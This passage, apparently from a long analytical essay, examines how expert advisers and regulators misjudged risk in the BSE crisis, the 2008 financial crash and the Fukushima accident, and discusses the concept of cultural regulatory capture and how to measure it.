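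If he was right, the group had mixed a scientific judgement about which tissues were dangerous with a political guess about what ministers would tolerate. Advisers may reasonably consider whether anyone will follow their advice, but readers of the 1989 report took it for a purely scientific opinion and would naturally have concluded that the experts saw no need for a ban. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that this ambiguity suited both sides, because ministers could claim to be following the science and the scientists appeared influential.

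The guess also turned out to be wrong, or at least soon out of date. In November 1989, nine months after the report, the ministry banned brains and certain other organs from human food. It had learned that one of its advisers, working privately as a consultant, had recommended a similar ban to the pet-food industry. Pet-food and meat companies had also told the ministry that they would remove the organs voluntarily, and ministers did not want to look slower than them. The ban cost little because the organs had little commercial value. In the meantime, by one estimate, people had eaten about 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the disease's incubation period.

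The choice of advisers also mattered. A ministry official told the later public inquiry that the government needed outside bodies to make its statements credible and then depended on what they found, so the key was "who is on it, and the nature of their investigations". The ministry kept out the Public Health Laboratory Service, the national body that tracked new infections. The chief medical officer for Wales recalled that officials feared including it would look like admitting a risk to people. Other experts were simply far from London. According to the London Review of Books' *The BSE Inquiry*, some highly qualified scientists, vets and public health doctors in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had only a marginal role.

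### Two readings of the evidence

In 1998 a new government set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. The inquiry planned to report within a year, but it heard from more than 600 witnesses and published its 16-volume report in October 2000 (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024). In its catalogue of Southwood's papers, the Centre calls his own report "pivotal" to the inquiry.

Phillips and his colleagues criticised the government for its campaign of reassurance, whose object, they wrote, "was sedation". They found that people had treated Southwood's provisional opinion as a scientific certainty. But they thought that ministers and officials had sincerely believed the risk to be remote, had feared an alarmist overreaction, and had wanted to protect human health. They concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers at the expense of consumers, and that most of its policies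 had been right, though often late or badly enforced.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find these conclusions hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence. They think the government covertly put agricultural sales and public spending ahead of health. In a later book, Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005) trace how the ministry became oriented towards producers.

The harsher reading is more convincing for 1987 and early 1988, because MacGregor's office recorded money and exports as his reasons for refusing to remove sick animals. The later years are less clear. Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'* asks how people would have judged officials who destroyed the beef trade in the 1980s over a disease that then proved to be a harmless form of scrapie. The question is fair, but it is a much better defence of refusing expensive measures than of refusing cheap ones. A sincere belief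 that beef was safe would also explain the editing of SEAC's paper, since an official with that belief might see the doubts as needlessly provocative.

The affair fits the usual idea of regulatory capture poorly. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that the industry caused the weak policy, but some companies were ready to go further than the ministry, which seems to have defended what it imagined the industry's interests to be. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone blame the ministry's double duty to promote farming and protect consumers. They report that European countries that gave both jobs to one institution, such as Ireland, were generally less cautious than those that divided them, such as Austria. Countries that depend on beef exports may also be more likely to combine the two jobs, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that combining them made countries less cautious.

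### The reversal of March 1996

In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in very young patients. SEAC reviewed the first ten cases and concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. It told ministers, for whom the conclusion was highly unwelcome, and the health secretary announced it to Parliament on 20 March 1996. This showed that the standing committee could still contradict the government once the evidence was strong.

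The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain. In 1999 one leading researcher thought the eventual toll could be anywhere from about a hundred to a million. More than 180,000 cattle developed BSE, about nine times as many as Southwood's group had expected. Britain lost beef exports worth £700 million a year, and its agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis by 2001.

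Given what it knew in 1989, the working party might have been right to call the risk remote, because unlikely things sometimes happen. It is harder to excuse how little the official message changed after the cat fell ill. The estimate rested on a comparison with sheep, so it should have become less reassuring once the disease appeared in a cat, since scrapie doesn't infect cats.

### From BSE to Covid-19

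The government made some of the changes that the ministry's critics had wanted. In 2000 it gave food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency, and SEAC began to set out the consequences of several options and leave the choice to ministers. Twenty years later, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government published the minutes of its main scientific advisory group, though only after pressure. Departments planning for a pandemic had not been trying to protect an industry's sales, but they had still relied on a 2011 strategy that considered only influenza and dealt more with the effects of an outbreak than with stopping its spread, as The Irish Times' *British public let down by flawed planning for Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2024) explains. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first findings, *Report and Recommendations In Brief* (July 2024), blamed "groupthink" among advisers and said that they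 had lacked the freedom to express differing opinions. Civil Service World reports that the inquiry considered this a "systemic flaw" shared by officials, experts and ministers. The inquiry used "groupthink" more loosely than Janis had. These planners shared a framing of the problem, but they were not a close-knit group in a crisis, and they had years in which to ask about other diseases. Ministers had also changed less than the committees. Over BSE they had claimed more certainty than their advisers gave them, and before Covid-19 they often failed to challenge the advice they received. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, covered the response to the pandemic and estimated that acting sooner could have saved more than 20,000 lives (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). To make dissent routine, the inquiry had already recommended that governments bring in "red teams", outsiders whose job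 is to challenge plans and the assumptions behind them.

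## 2007 to 2012: bank supervisors before the crash, tsunami experts before Fukushima

Even a red team would find assumptions harder to challenge when they are built into a technical method, especially one that comes from the industry the government oversees. American financial regulators before the crash of 2008 and Japanese tsunami experts before the Fukushima accident of 2011 both relied on such methods. The regulators weren't advisers in the usual sense, because they also made the decisions, but they depended on the banks for many of their estimates of risk.

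### Investment banks' own models

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of $100 and debts of $90 can lose $10 and still repay everyone. Regulators set a minimum for capital, so somebody has to estimate how much the assets might lose. For broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had traditionally made this estimate itself, by fixing the percentage of each type of security that a firm had to deduct from its capital.

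In 2004 the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* allowed the largest firms to calculate the deductions with the mathematical models they already used to manage their own risks. The agency described this as a response to the firms' requests. It expected 11 firms to apply, and their deductions to fall by about 40 per cent on average, or $13 billion altogether.

In return, a firm that used the models and had no other main regulator had to let the SEC supervise its whole group, including the parts that nobody had regulated before. This suited the firms too, because the European Union would otherwise have restricted their business there. By the SEC's estimates, this supervision was worth more to the firms than the lower capital requirements. Five firms would together save $40 million a year by not having to set up separate European holding companies, while all 11 would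 gain about $26 million a year by putting the freed capital to better use.

The main tool was value at risk, the loss that a firm does not expect to exceed over a given period at a given level of confidence. The rule set the period at ten business days and the confidence level at 99 per cent, and firms had to deduct at least three times the resulting figure.

Value at risk at 99 per cent confidence does not measure how large losses could be in the worst 1 per cent of cases. Suppose a trade earns $1 million in 199 fortnights out of 200 and loses $300 million in the other one. The trade loses money on average, yet the model shows no loss, and multiplying zero by three still gives zero.

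The models also depended on assumptions about which losses would happen together. Suppose 100 mortgages back a bond that loses money only if more than 20 of the borrowers default, and each borrower has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that house prices fall across the country, and that each borrower has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting if they fall and a 3.7 per cent chance if they don't. Each borrower's overall chance of defaulting is still about 5 per cent, but the bond now loses money about 1 time in 20. An analyst whose data came from years of rising house prices would have had little reason to choose the second set of assumptions. Rasmussen's team had faced the same difficulty in judging whether pumps would fail together, because a single fitter might have assembled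 them all wrongly.

The SEC received 20 letters about its proposal, 17 of them from banks, brokers and their trade associations. Only one letter questioned using models to lower capital. Leonard Bole, a risk-management consultant in Indiana, wrote that similar models had failed Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists his letter alongside those of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Anyone could have written in, but most people who stood to lose from a bank's collapse had no reason to know that the proposal existed.

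### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five investment banks whose groups the SEC supervised directly under the new rule. In the week of 10 March 2008 its lenders stopped lending to it, and by that Sunday it had agreed to be sold to JP Morgan, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the firm's own figures showed that it met the capital requirement throughout, including in its last week.

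Bear Stearns's assets were about 33 times its equity, so a 3 per cent fall in their value would have wiped out nearly all of that equity. The firm had passed the SEC's liquidity test. The rules required it to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and in early March 2008 it had about $21 billion. But the test assumed that a firm in trouble could still borrow against good collateral for a year. Bear Stearns could not borrow enough even against such collateral, and it collapsed within a week.

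The 2004 rule probably did less to increase the largest firms' borrowing than critics later claimed. The critics said it had abolished a limit on debt of 15 times capital, but firms had been able to choose between that limit and another test, and the largest had long used the other test. The rule's effect on the supervisors is easier to document.

The inspector general hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor, to read the SEC staff's internal memos. In 2005 Bear Stearns had proposed testing itself against sharp falls in the value of mortgage securities, but Kyle found no sign that it had run those tests or discussed them with the SEC before 2007. Its models did not seem to include house prices or how often borrowers fell behind. In 2006 the SEC staff noticed trouble at one of the firm's subsidiaries that closely resembled the next year's crisis in subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor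 credit). They did not press the firm to plan for a general collapse of the mortgage market or to reduce its holdings. Kyle also found that the firm's traders used their own models, so the risk figures the SEC received may have meant little to them.

The SEC staff replied that the firm's tests were consistent with industry practice, and that the entire banking sector had failed to foresee such a large fall in housing. This is a fair defence against a charge of unusual carelessness, but it also shows that the staff judged Bear Stearns against other banks, much as Thiokol's engineers had compared each damaged ring with earlier damaged rings. Comparing banks would not reveal a danger that every bank's models left out.

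By late September 2008, Lehman had failed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC then ended the programme but kept the method. An American Banker opinion piece, *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books*, later complained that the six largest firms were still using the method.

### What the Federal Reserve discussed

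The SEC watched individual firms, while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates and publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used transcripts from 2000 to 2008 to find out why the committee was slow to recognise the crisis.

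The researchers began with topic modelling, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic and estimates how much of each passage belongs to it. Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment, dominated the discussions throughout. Committee members also discussed housing, subprime loans and the securities that banks made from them, but these remained separate topics. The researchers then read the transcripts closely and found the same separation. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Why the Federal Reserve failed to see the financial crisis of 2008* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study, says that even in December 2007 the committee showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious financial crisis was developing.

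The economists' framing could mislead them. Suppose home-building makes up 6 per cent of the economy and falls by a third. Output drops by 2 per cent, which is painful but familiar. Suppose also that lenders lose $100 billion on bad mortgages. That is less than 1 per cent of what the United States then produced in a year, so a macroeconomist might reasonably conclude that the country could absorb it. But if the losses fall on firms with assets 33 times their capital, they wipe out the capital behind $3.3 trillion of assets, and those firms must raise new capital or sell assets. To anticipate this, the committee had to connect house prices to the securities, and the securities to the banks' borrowing.

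The word counts alone are weak evidence, since a transcript may separate topics only because the agenda did. The researchers also knew which topics would turn out to be connected, and the committee did not. Their case therefore depends mainly on the close reading. A second group, Golub, Kaya and Reay, studied many kinds of Federal Reserve documents and concluded that officials knew about the relevant developments but seldom paid attention to them. If they are right, more data would not have helped much. In a summary on VoxEU, they report that only 12 of 14,253 public documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, whose collapse had resembled the 2008 crisis on a smaller scale.

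Neither explanation requires bankers to have influenced the committee. Macroeconomics came from universities, and macroeconomists had good reasons to trust it after two decades of mostly steady growth. But they left the inner workings of banks to the banks and their immediate supervisors, who were relying on the banks' models.

### Rajan's warning

In August 2005 an annual conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, honoured Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve. Raghuram Rajan, research director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned the central bankers there about finance. He began by saying that these were his personal views, according to the text of his talk, *The Greenspan Era* (2005).

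In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) argued that the way investment managers were paid encouraged dangerous behaviour. A manager who has to beat rivals can do so by taking a risk that pays a little in most years and loses heavily in a rare bad one. If each year has a 1 in 20 chance of being bad, he has a 60 per cent chance of looking skilful for ten years running. He is also safer copying other managers, because nobody will single him out for a loss they all share. Value at risk handles these kinds of risk worst. Rajan concluded that economies might, under some conditions, be more exposed to turmoil from the financial sector than in the past, and suggested ways to reduce managers' incentive to take excessive risks.

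Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the official reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and new technology, in a stable economy, would generally make people better off. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, was blunter, calling the basic premise of Rajan's paper "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided" (Kansas City Fed, 2005). He compared finance to transport, where people had gradually come to rely on vehicles and services that others provided, and travelled far more as a result.

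Summers's comparison was a reasonable argument about benefits. Rajan had not predicted a fall in house prices or given a date, and people at a conference cannot treat every warning as a forecast. But neither point settled how much of this rare, severe risk the banks were holding, which their supervisors had the power to investigate. Rajan did not suffer for speaking out. He kept his post until the end of 2006 and later ran India's central bank. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger* (2026) describes how most of the audience politely dismissed him because business was so good.

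### The IMF's evaluation

The IMF regularly reviews its members' economies and advises their governments, so it could have given the United States an outside opinion. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views were similar to those of the Federal Reserve even when strains in housing and finance were evident. As late as the summer of 2008, the IMF's managers believed the United States had avoided a hard landing.

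The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) tried to explain this. A press report reprinted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) quotes its main conclusion, which blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture", a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis, and incomplete methods of analysis. The evaluators used "intellectual capture" to mean that IMF staff deferred to the reputation and expertise of the officials they were reviewing. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a similar kind of influence through status. Many staff also believed they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders only so far, and the United States was the largest.

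The IMF and the Federal Reserve had much the same figures, so shared evidence could explain some of their agreement. But even after house prices began to fall, the IMF expected no serious effect on the financial system or other countries.

The IMF's *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2011) listed improvements, including more research on the links between finance and the wider economy and compulsory stability assessments for countries with important financial centres. The staff thought it would be harder to make sure this work led to frank discussion of weaknesses, at least in private when they could not speak in public. Speaking privately may well make a government more willing to listen, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the adviser gave a warning.

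### How Japan's engineers calculated tsunami heights

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast from the late 1960s. It cut down a coastal bluff and put the first four reactors about 10 metres above the sea. The American Nuclear Society notes that this made it easier to bring in equipment by ship. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile.

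In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers set up a subcommittee to work out a better method, which it published in February 2002. More than half of its 30 or so members worked for electricity companies, their research institute or their affiliates, and the companies paid for the research. Others were leading academic tsunami experts. The government's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had no comparable method and in practice accepted this one.

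Engineers using the method first collected records of past tsunamis and worked out what movement of the sea floor would reproduce the recorded heights. They then divided the sea floor into zones and assigned each one a large earthquake based on the zone's history. Finally, they varied the position, depth and angle of each earthquake within a plausible range, calculated the wave for each variation and took the highest. This last step was cautious, and the resulting heights averaged about twice those in the historical record.

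The method was much less cautious about zones with no recorded disaster. Some earthquakes close to the Japan Trench, a deep groove in the sea floor parallel to the coast, cause little shaking on land but enormous waves. One of these "tsunami earthquakes" killed about 22,000 people north of Fukushima in 1896, and another struck well to the south in 1677. Nobody had a record of one off Fukushima itself, so the method did not include one there. But the useful records covered only about 400 years. If such an earthquake occurs off Fukushima once in 1,000 years on average, 400 years of records have a 67 per cent chance of containing no example.

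TEPCO applied the method in 2002 and got a height of 5.7 metres. It raised some pump motors, and the regulator accepted the result.

### The forecast of 2002 and the estimate of 2008

In July 2002, five months after the engineers published their method, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government panel of earthquake scientists, drew a different conclusion from similar records. It counted three tsunami earthquakes along the whole trench in about 400 years, and saw no geological reason why the next could not occur off Fukushima. That rate, about one every 133 years, implies about a 20 per cent chance of another in the next 30 years. Each would affect roughly a quarter of the trench, so the chance for any one stretch was about 6 per cent.

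The engineers treated a gap in the records as a reason to leave the earthquake out, whereas the panel thought such a gap was to be expected in a short history. Experts could honestly disagree about how to interpret the gap. The panel itself later rated the forecast's reliability as fairly low, and the government's disaster-planning council did not adopt the forecast.

TEPCO's engineers took the possibility of a large tsunami seriously enough to investigate it. In 2006 the regulator had ordered companies to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary modelled what would happen if an earthquake like that of 1896 struck off Fukushima. It calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres on the southern side of the site, almost 6 metres above the ground on which the first four reactors stood. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four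 years to build.

The engineers presented this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. On 31 July 2008 he decided to ask the civil engineers' subcommittee to study whether TEPCO should use the forecast. In the meantime, the company would keep using the 2002 method. It did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

Geologists were also studying an older disaster, the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had left sand far inland. At a meeting of the regulator's experts in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO had left it out. The regulator let the company deal with the tsunami later.

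On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured several sections of the sea floor at once. The tsunami reached about 15 metres above sea level around the first four reactors and disabled most of the plant's emergency power. Three reactor cores melted. One air-cooled generator survived at the fifth and sixth reactors, which stood on slightly higher ground, and it kept both cores cool. The panel had not predicted an earthquake of this size, so the close match between the 2008 estimate and the actual height was partly luck.

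### The parliamentary inquiry and the courts

Japan's parliament created its own investigative commission, the NAIIC, in October 2011. It was the first such body to have parliamentary powers and independence from the bureaucracy. The commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

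The commission described a regulator that knew less than the companies and came to depend on them. The regulator and TEPCO had both understood since 2006 that water above ground level at Fukushima could cut off all power, but the regulator did not make TEPCO act. The commission also had records of the electricity companies lobbying against stricter rules that might have led to shutdowns or lawsuits. This case comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the British beef case, where the ministry often protected the industry without being asked.

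In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa also blamed Japanese culture, including obedience and reluctance to question authority. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because Okamura, the government's earthquake panel and TEPCO's own engineers belonged to the same culture and all raised the problem.

The main objection to the commission is that the warning seems convincing only in hindsight. Japanese judges have examined this question in detail and disagreed. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered a sea wall, TEPCO would have designed it for the predicted wave, and the real one, which was much larger and came from a different direction, would still have flooded the plant. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought that watertight buildings could have prevented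 the accident.

A month later, the Tokyo District Court found the 2002 forecast reliable enough to require action and ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive on charges of criminal negligence. The Tokyo High Court reversed the District Court's judgment that June because it did not think the forecast gave the executives enough reason to expect such a tsunami.

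These rulings are strong evidence on whether individuals should pay or go to prison, but weaker evidence on whether the risk assessment was independent. Judges in the criminal case gave weight to the fact that the regulator and other bodies had not adopted the forecast either. That is a sensible way to judge an executive's personal guilt. But if the industry helped write the method that everyone used, its wide use is poor evidence that the danger was remote.

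### Why the contrary assessments changed so little

Secrecy had kept the Franck Report and the advice on the Fermi reactor from the public, but it explains much less here. Rajan's paper and the earthquake panel's forecast were public, and only TEPCO's own estimate stayed inside the company. Rajan and the panel's members also held prominent positions.

However, the regulators did not have to answer either warning with a calculation. The SEC could approve a bank's capital without saying what would happen to the bank if house prices fell by a fifth. The Japanese regulator could accept 5.7 metres without explaining why it had set aside a forecast from another part of the same government. *Fukushima accident underscores need for US to seek out new information* (2014) reports that a US National Academy of Sciences committee concluded from the accident that companies and regulators must actively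 seek out new information about hazards and act on it. TEPCO had sought out such information by 2008 but failed to act on it.

Muto sent the question back to the group that had written the existing method. This was defensible, because the group included the country's best tsunami experts and no company can rebuild a plant after every new paper. On the panel's figures, the chance that the earthquake would strike during three years of study was only about 0.6 per cent. But the accident has cost Japan more than 20 trillion yen, and 0.6 per cent of that is 120 billion yen. An expected loss that large would have justified many inexpensive protections, such as watertight doors and generators on higher ground, while the experts deliberated. Referring the question without changing the plant in the meantime meant treating the old answer as correct until someone proved otherwise.

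Simple limits can reduce this dependence on the industry's methods. American bank regulators, unlike the SEC, kept a cap on leverage alongside their model-based rules. An outsider can check such a cap without accepting a bank's view of which losses are likely, much as anyone with a map could check Teller's safety distance for reactors. Still, several banks subject to the cap needed rescuing in 2008.

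Farther down the Japanese coast, Ibaraki prefecture was preparing flood maps for its residents, and in 2007 it published its own estimate of the tsunami that might reach the Tokai nuclear plant. The figure was nearly a metre higher than the one the plant's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had calculated with the engineers' method. The company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. In March 2011 the water there rose to about 5.4 metres. It got into one section where workers had not finished sealing the wall, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

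## 2013 to 2025: attempts to define and measure cultural capture

Central bankers met again at Jackson Hole in August 2008, three years after Rajan's warning and about three weeks before Lehman Brothers failed. The economist Willem Buiter argued that "cognitive regulatory capture" partly explained how the Federal Reserve had responded to the growing panic. He thought officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they regulated.

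Many people shared this intuition, and *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes several of them. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used "cognitive capture" for supervisors' habit of solving problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the rules on it. The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought that people who associated with Wall Street came to believe that what was good for Wall Street was good for America. Such phrases are easy to misuse, because anyone can apply them to people who disagree with them. A 2012 Bank of England speech claimed that "intellectual capture is alive and well", citing as proof that intelligent commentators believed what the speaker considered myths about bank borrowing.

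Before researchers could study how officials come to adopt bankers' views, they needed an explanation of the process, since "osmosis" only names it. Kwak tried to provide one in a chapter of the book that Carpenter and Moss edited. He called the process "cultural capture", "cultural" because it works through unstated shared understandings and "capture" because it can lead to the same policies as a bribe. In his account, an official is more likely to adopt a position if she sees its advocate as a member of her own group, if the advocate has higher status than she does, or if the two belong to the same social network. For example, all three could apply to a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school as the official, earns several times as much, and sends her children to the same school as the official's children.

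### Identity

When psychologists sort strangers into groups by chance or by some trivial trait, people tend to give more money to members of their own group, reward them more and punish them less. Groups invented in a laboratory may not tell us much, so Kwak also cites an experiment with real groups. The Swiss army randomly assigned people in an officer training programme to platoons. The participants were more trusting and more trustworthy towards members of their own platoon than towards members of other platoons. Because the assignment was random, the officers had not chosen comrades who were already like them, so belonging to the platoon must have made the difference.

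An official's idea of her own job can have a similar effect. Suppose a bank tells two officials that a rule raises the cost of credit. Both want ordinary people to prosper, but the one who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will find the argument more congenial than the one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies. Before 2010, no American agency's main duty was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators for that reason. Kwak describes a visit that year to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An executive from the institution introduced himself to an employee of the agency that regulated it, thinking this person was one of the visitors. The regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

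### Status

The main experiment on status used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Before playing, everyone took a trivia quiz, and the researchers named some players "stars". The players believed the stars had earned the title in the quiz, but the researchers had in effect assigned it at random. Other players offered the stars more money, perhaps because they thought that people who are good at quizzes deserve more. But in related experiments with markets, high-status players did better even when everyone could see that chance alone had decided their status.

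People also adopt the ideas of those they admire, even on subjects unrelated to the reason for the admiration. Kwak cites a society in which people listen more to the best turtle hunters on public affairs. Before the crash, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. Kwak describes officials who could not follow the mathematics of value at risk and had to choose between the old capital rules and the new models. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had little practical testing, but leading scholars supported them.

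Deferring to a leading mathematician on a point of mathematics is often sensible, because her reputation is evidence that she is right. An official who lets that reputation persuade him about house prices is making a mistake, but an outside observer cannot tell the two kinds of deference apart.

### Relationships

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited some finance bloggers to meet senior officials. The only material benefit was cookies, but one of the bloggers, Steve Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had left more sympathetic to the officials and had therefore "been corrupted, a little".

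A study of supermarket cashiers gives firmer evidence that people care about the opinion of those they see regularly. A cashier's speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind her were, because they could watch her work. The effect disappeared if her shifts seldom overlapped with theirs. The people who see regulators at work are mostly from the industry. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the commission that oversees American derivatives markets, said that more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations.

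### From the experiments to a committee

The decisions in these studies are very different from those of a committee that advises on reactors or cattle disease. Players in a bargaining game decide how to treat another person and have hardly any evidence to examine, whereas an adviser has to decide whether a claim about a pump is true. She may have thousands of pages to check it against, and may have to defend her answer in public. A Swiss officer could trust the members of his platoon with his money and still correct their mistakes in arithmetic. The experiments show that group membership and status can change behaviour when little else is at stake, but not how much they would change a professional judgement.

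The effect on a committee could also be larger than in the laboratory. Advisers may work with the same engineers for ten years, and there is often too little evidence about rare accidents to correct a belief they adopted for social reasons. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is technically complex, when the industry has high status and an appealing public purpose, and when its representatives resemble the regulators and know them socially. He told ProMarket that the technology industry fits part of this description, since people see it as the future, but that technology companies often have powerful opponents, such as the telecommunications companies that fought them over how to regulate internet traffic.

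### Sincere belief

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. A belief usually has several causes, and social influence mostly strengthens beliefs that already have respectable arguments behind them.

His example of late fees shows the difficulty. In the 1990s a customer in California sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule that late fees were a form of interest. Under that rule, the bank's card business had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had settled because the rules were favourable. Twenty-five states supported the customer and fifteen supported the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. The rule looks like a favour to the industry, but an honest official could have thought that a single set of rules would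 make credit cheaper for everyone, or that the agency had read the statute correctly.

The main objection is that cultural capture is just a new label for sincere belief. Kwak largely accepts that the beliefs are sincere, and told ProMarket that financial regulators before the crash "probably sincerely believed" they were doing right. If they also had plausible reasons, calling them captured seems to add only blame. Kwak replies that beliefs have causes, and that a government that guards only against bribery assumes no other influence matters. His reply justifies precautions, but it does not show that social influence changed any particular decision.

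The many decisions that favoured the banks don't prove cultural capture either. One of Kwak's other explanations is that presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who had wanted to loosen the rules long before they took office. Such selection requires no social influence from bankers. He also points out that people have always had friends and admired the rich, so these habits can't by themselves explain why regulation changed when it did. He suggests that they grew stronger as finance became harder to understand and the pay gap between bankers and officials widened.

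Occasionally a document or recording shows officials' attitudes more directly. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to study how it supervised banks, and he reported that some people thought supervisors showed banks "excessive deference". The New York Fed later hired Carmen Segarra to examine large banks. She secretly recorded a superior who wanted her to change her finding about Goldman Sachs's conflict-of-interest policy. The superior asked, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" According to ProMarket, the Fed dismissed her soon after she clashed with her superiors, and she sued, claiming she was dismissed because of the finding.

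Another such document is an email from the SEC's investigation of a mortgage deal that Goldman had arranged. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but his colleagues opposed him. In the email, the head of the investigating team expressed sympathy for defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, takes it as a rare direct sign of officials identifying with the people they police. He concedes that cause is generally hard to prove, and that the SEC might have lost the broader case, which would have been a good reason not to bring it. Whatever the influence was, it did not reach everyone in the agency, since Kidney had warned his colleagues in writing against adopting Wall Street's way of thinking.

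Heims (2025) argues in *The limits of regulatory capture* that people blame capture too readily when regulation fails. Heims traces how British regulators made their decisions about payment protection insurance, which was at the centre of one of the country's largest mis-selling scandals. Tracing decisions is slow, but it lets researchers weigh capture against other explanations, such as a lack of legal powers or a simple misjudgement.

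### The review of 2025

*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, found that scholars had described cultural capture in seven ways and proposed ten mechanisms for it.

According to *Cultural Capture of Competition Policy* (Broulik, 2022) and a related article, some writers use "cultural capture" to mean that industry representatives have a disproportionate social influence on officials' views. Other definitions that Broulik quotes require only that officials' perceptions come to match the industry's, so they would apply even to an adviser who came to agree with industry because of a good experiment. *Cultural capture among regulators* defines it more narrowly, as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour, bring them into line with those of the regulated, and marginalise other viewpoints.

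The part about other viewpoints is the most useful, because an outsider can check, without first deciding who was right, whether an agency invited critics, answered them or left them out. "Bias" is harder to establish, because a researcher needs some idea of what an unbiased regulator would have believed on the same evidence, and for a rare disaster that is often what is in dispute.

The review groups the ten mechanisms under five headings: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Earlier cases can illustrate them. The New York Fed's deference to banks suggests closeness. The Japanese subcommittee on tsunamis, which had many members from the electricity industry, was an example of homogeneity. British officials showed avoidance when they kept the national public health laboratories away from mad cow disease. The regulator's employee who told a bank executive "I'm one of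 you" revealed a shared identity, and officials who send their children to school with lobbyists' children share a network. The headings overlap a good deal with Kwak's list, but they don't include status, which he treated separately.

The review also proposes 33 behavioural indicators, signs of the five concepts that an observer could look for. Its lead author, Alexandra Chesterfield of the London School of Economics, described one sign of cultural capture in an article of July 2025. According to Mishra (2025), in *Why Cultural Capture Demands a Rethink of Regulatory Basics*, she observed that regulators start referring to firms as "clients". This sign is easy to measure, because anyone with an agency's letters can count how often the word appears each year. But public bodies of all kinds now call people clients, so a rising count might reflect a management fashion. The word would be stronger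 evidence of capture if it spread faster in teams that worked inside banks than in other teams.

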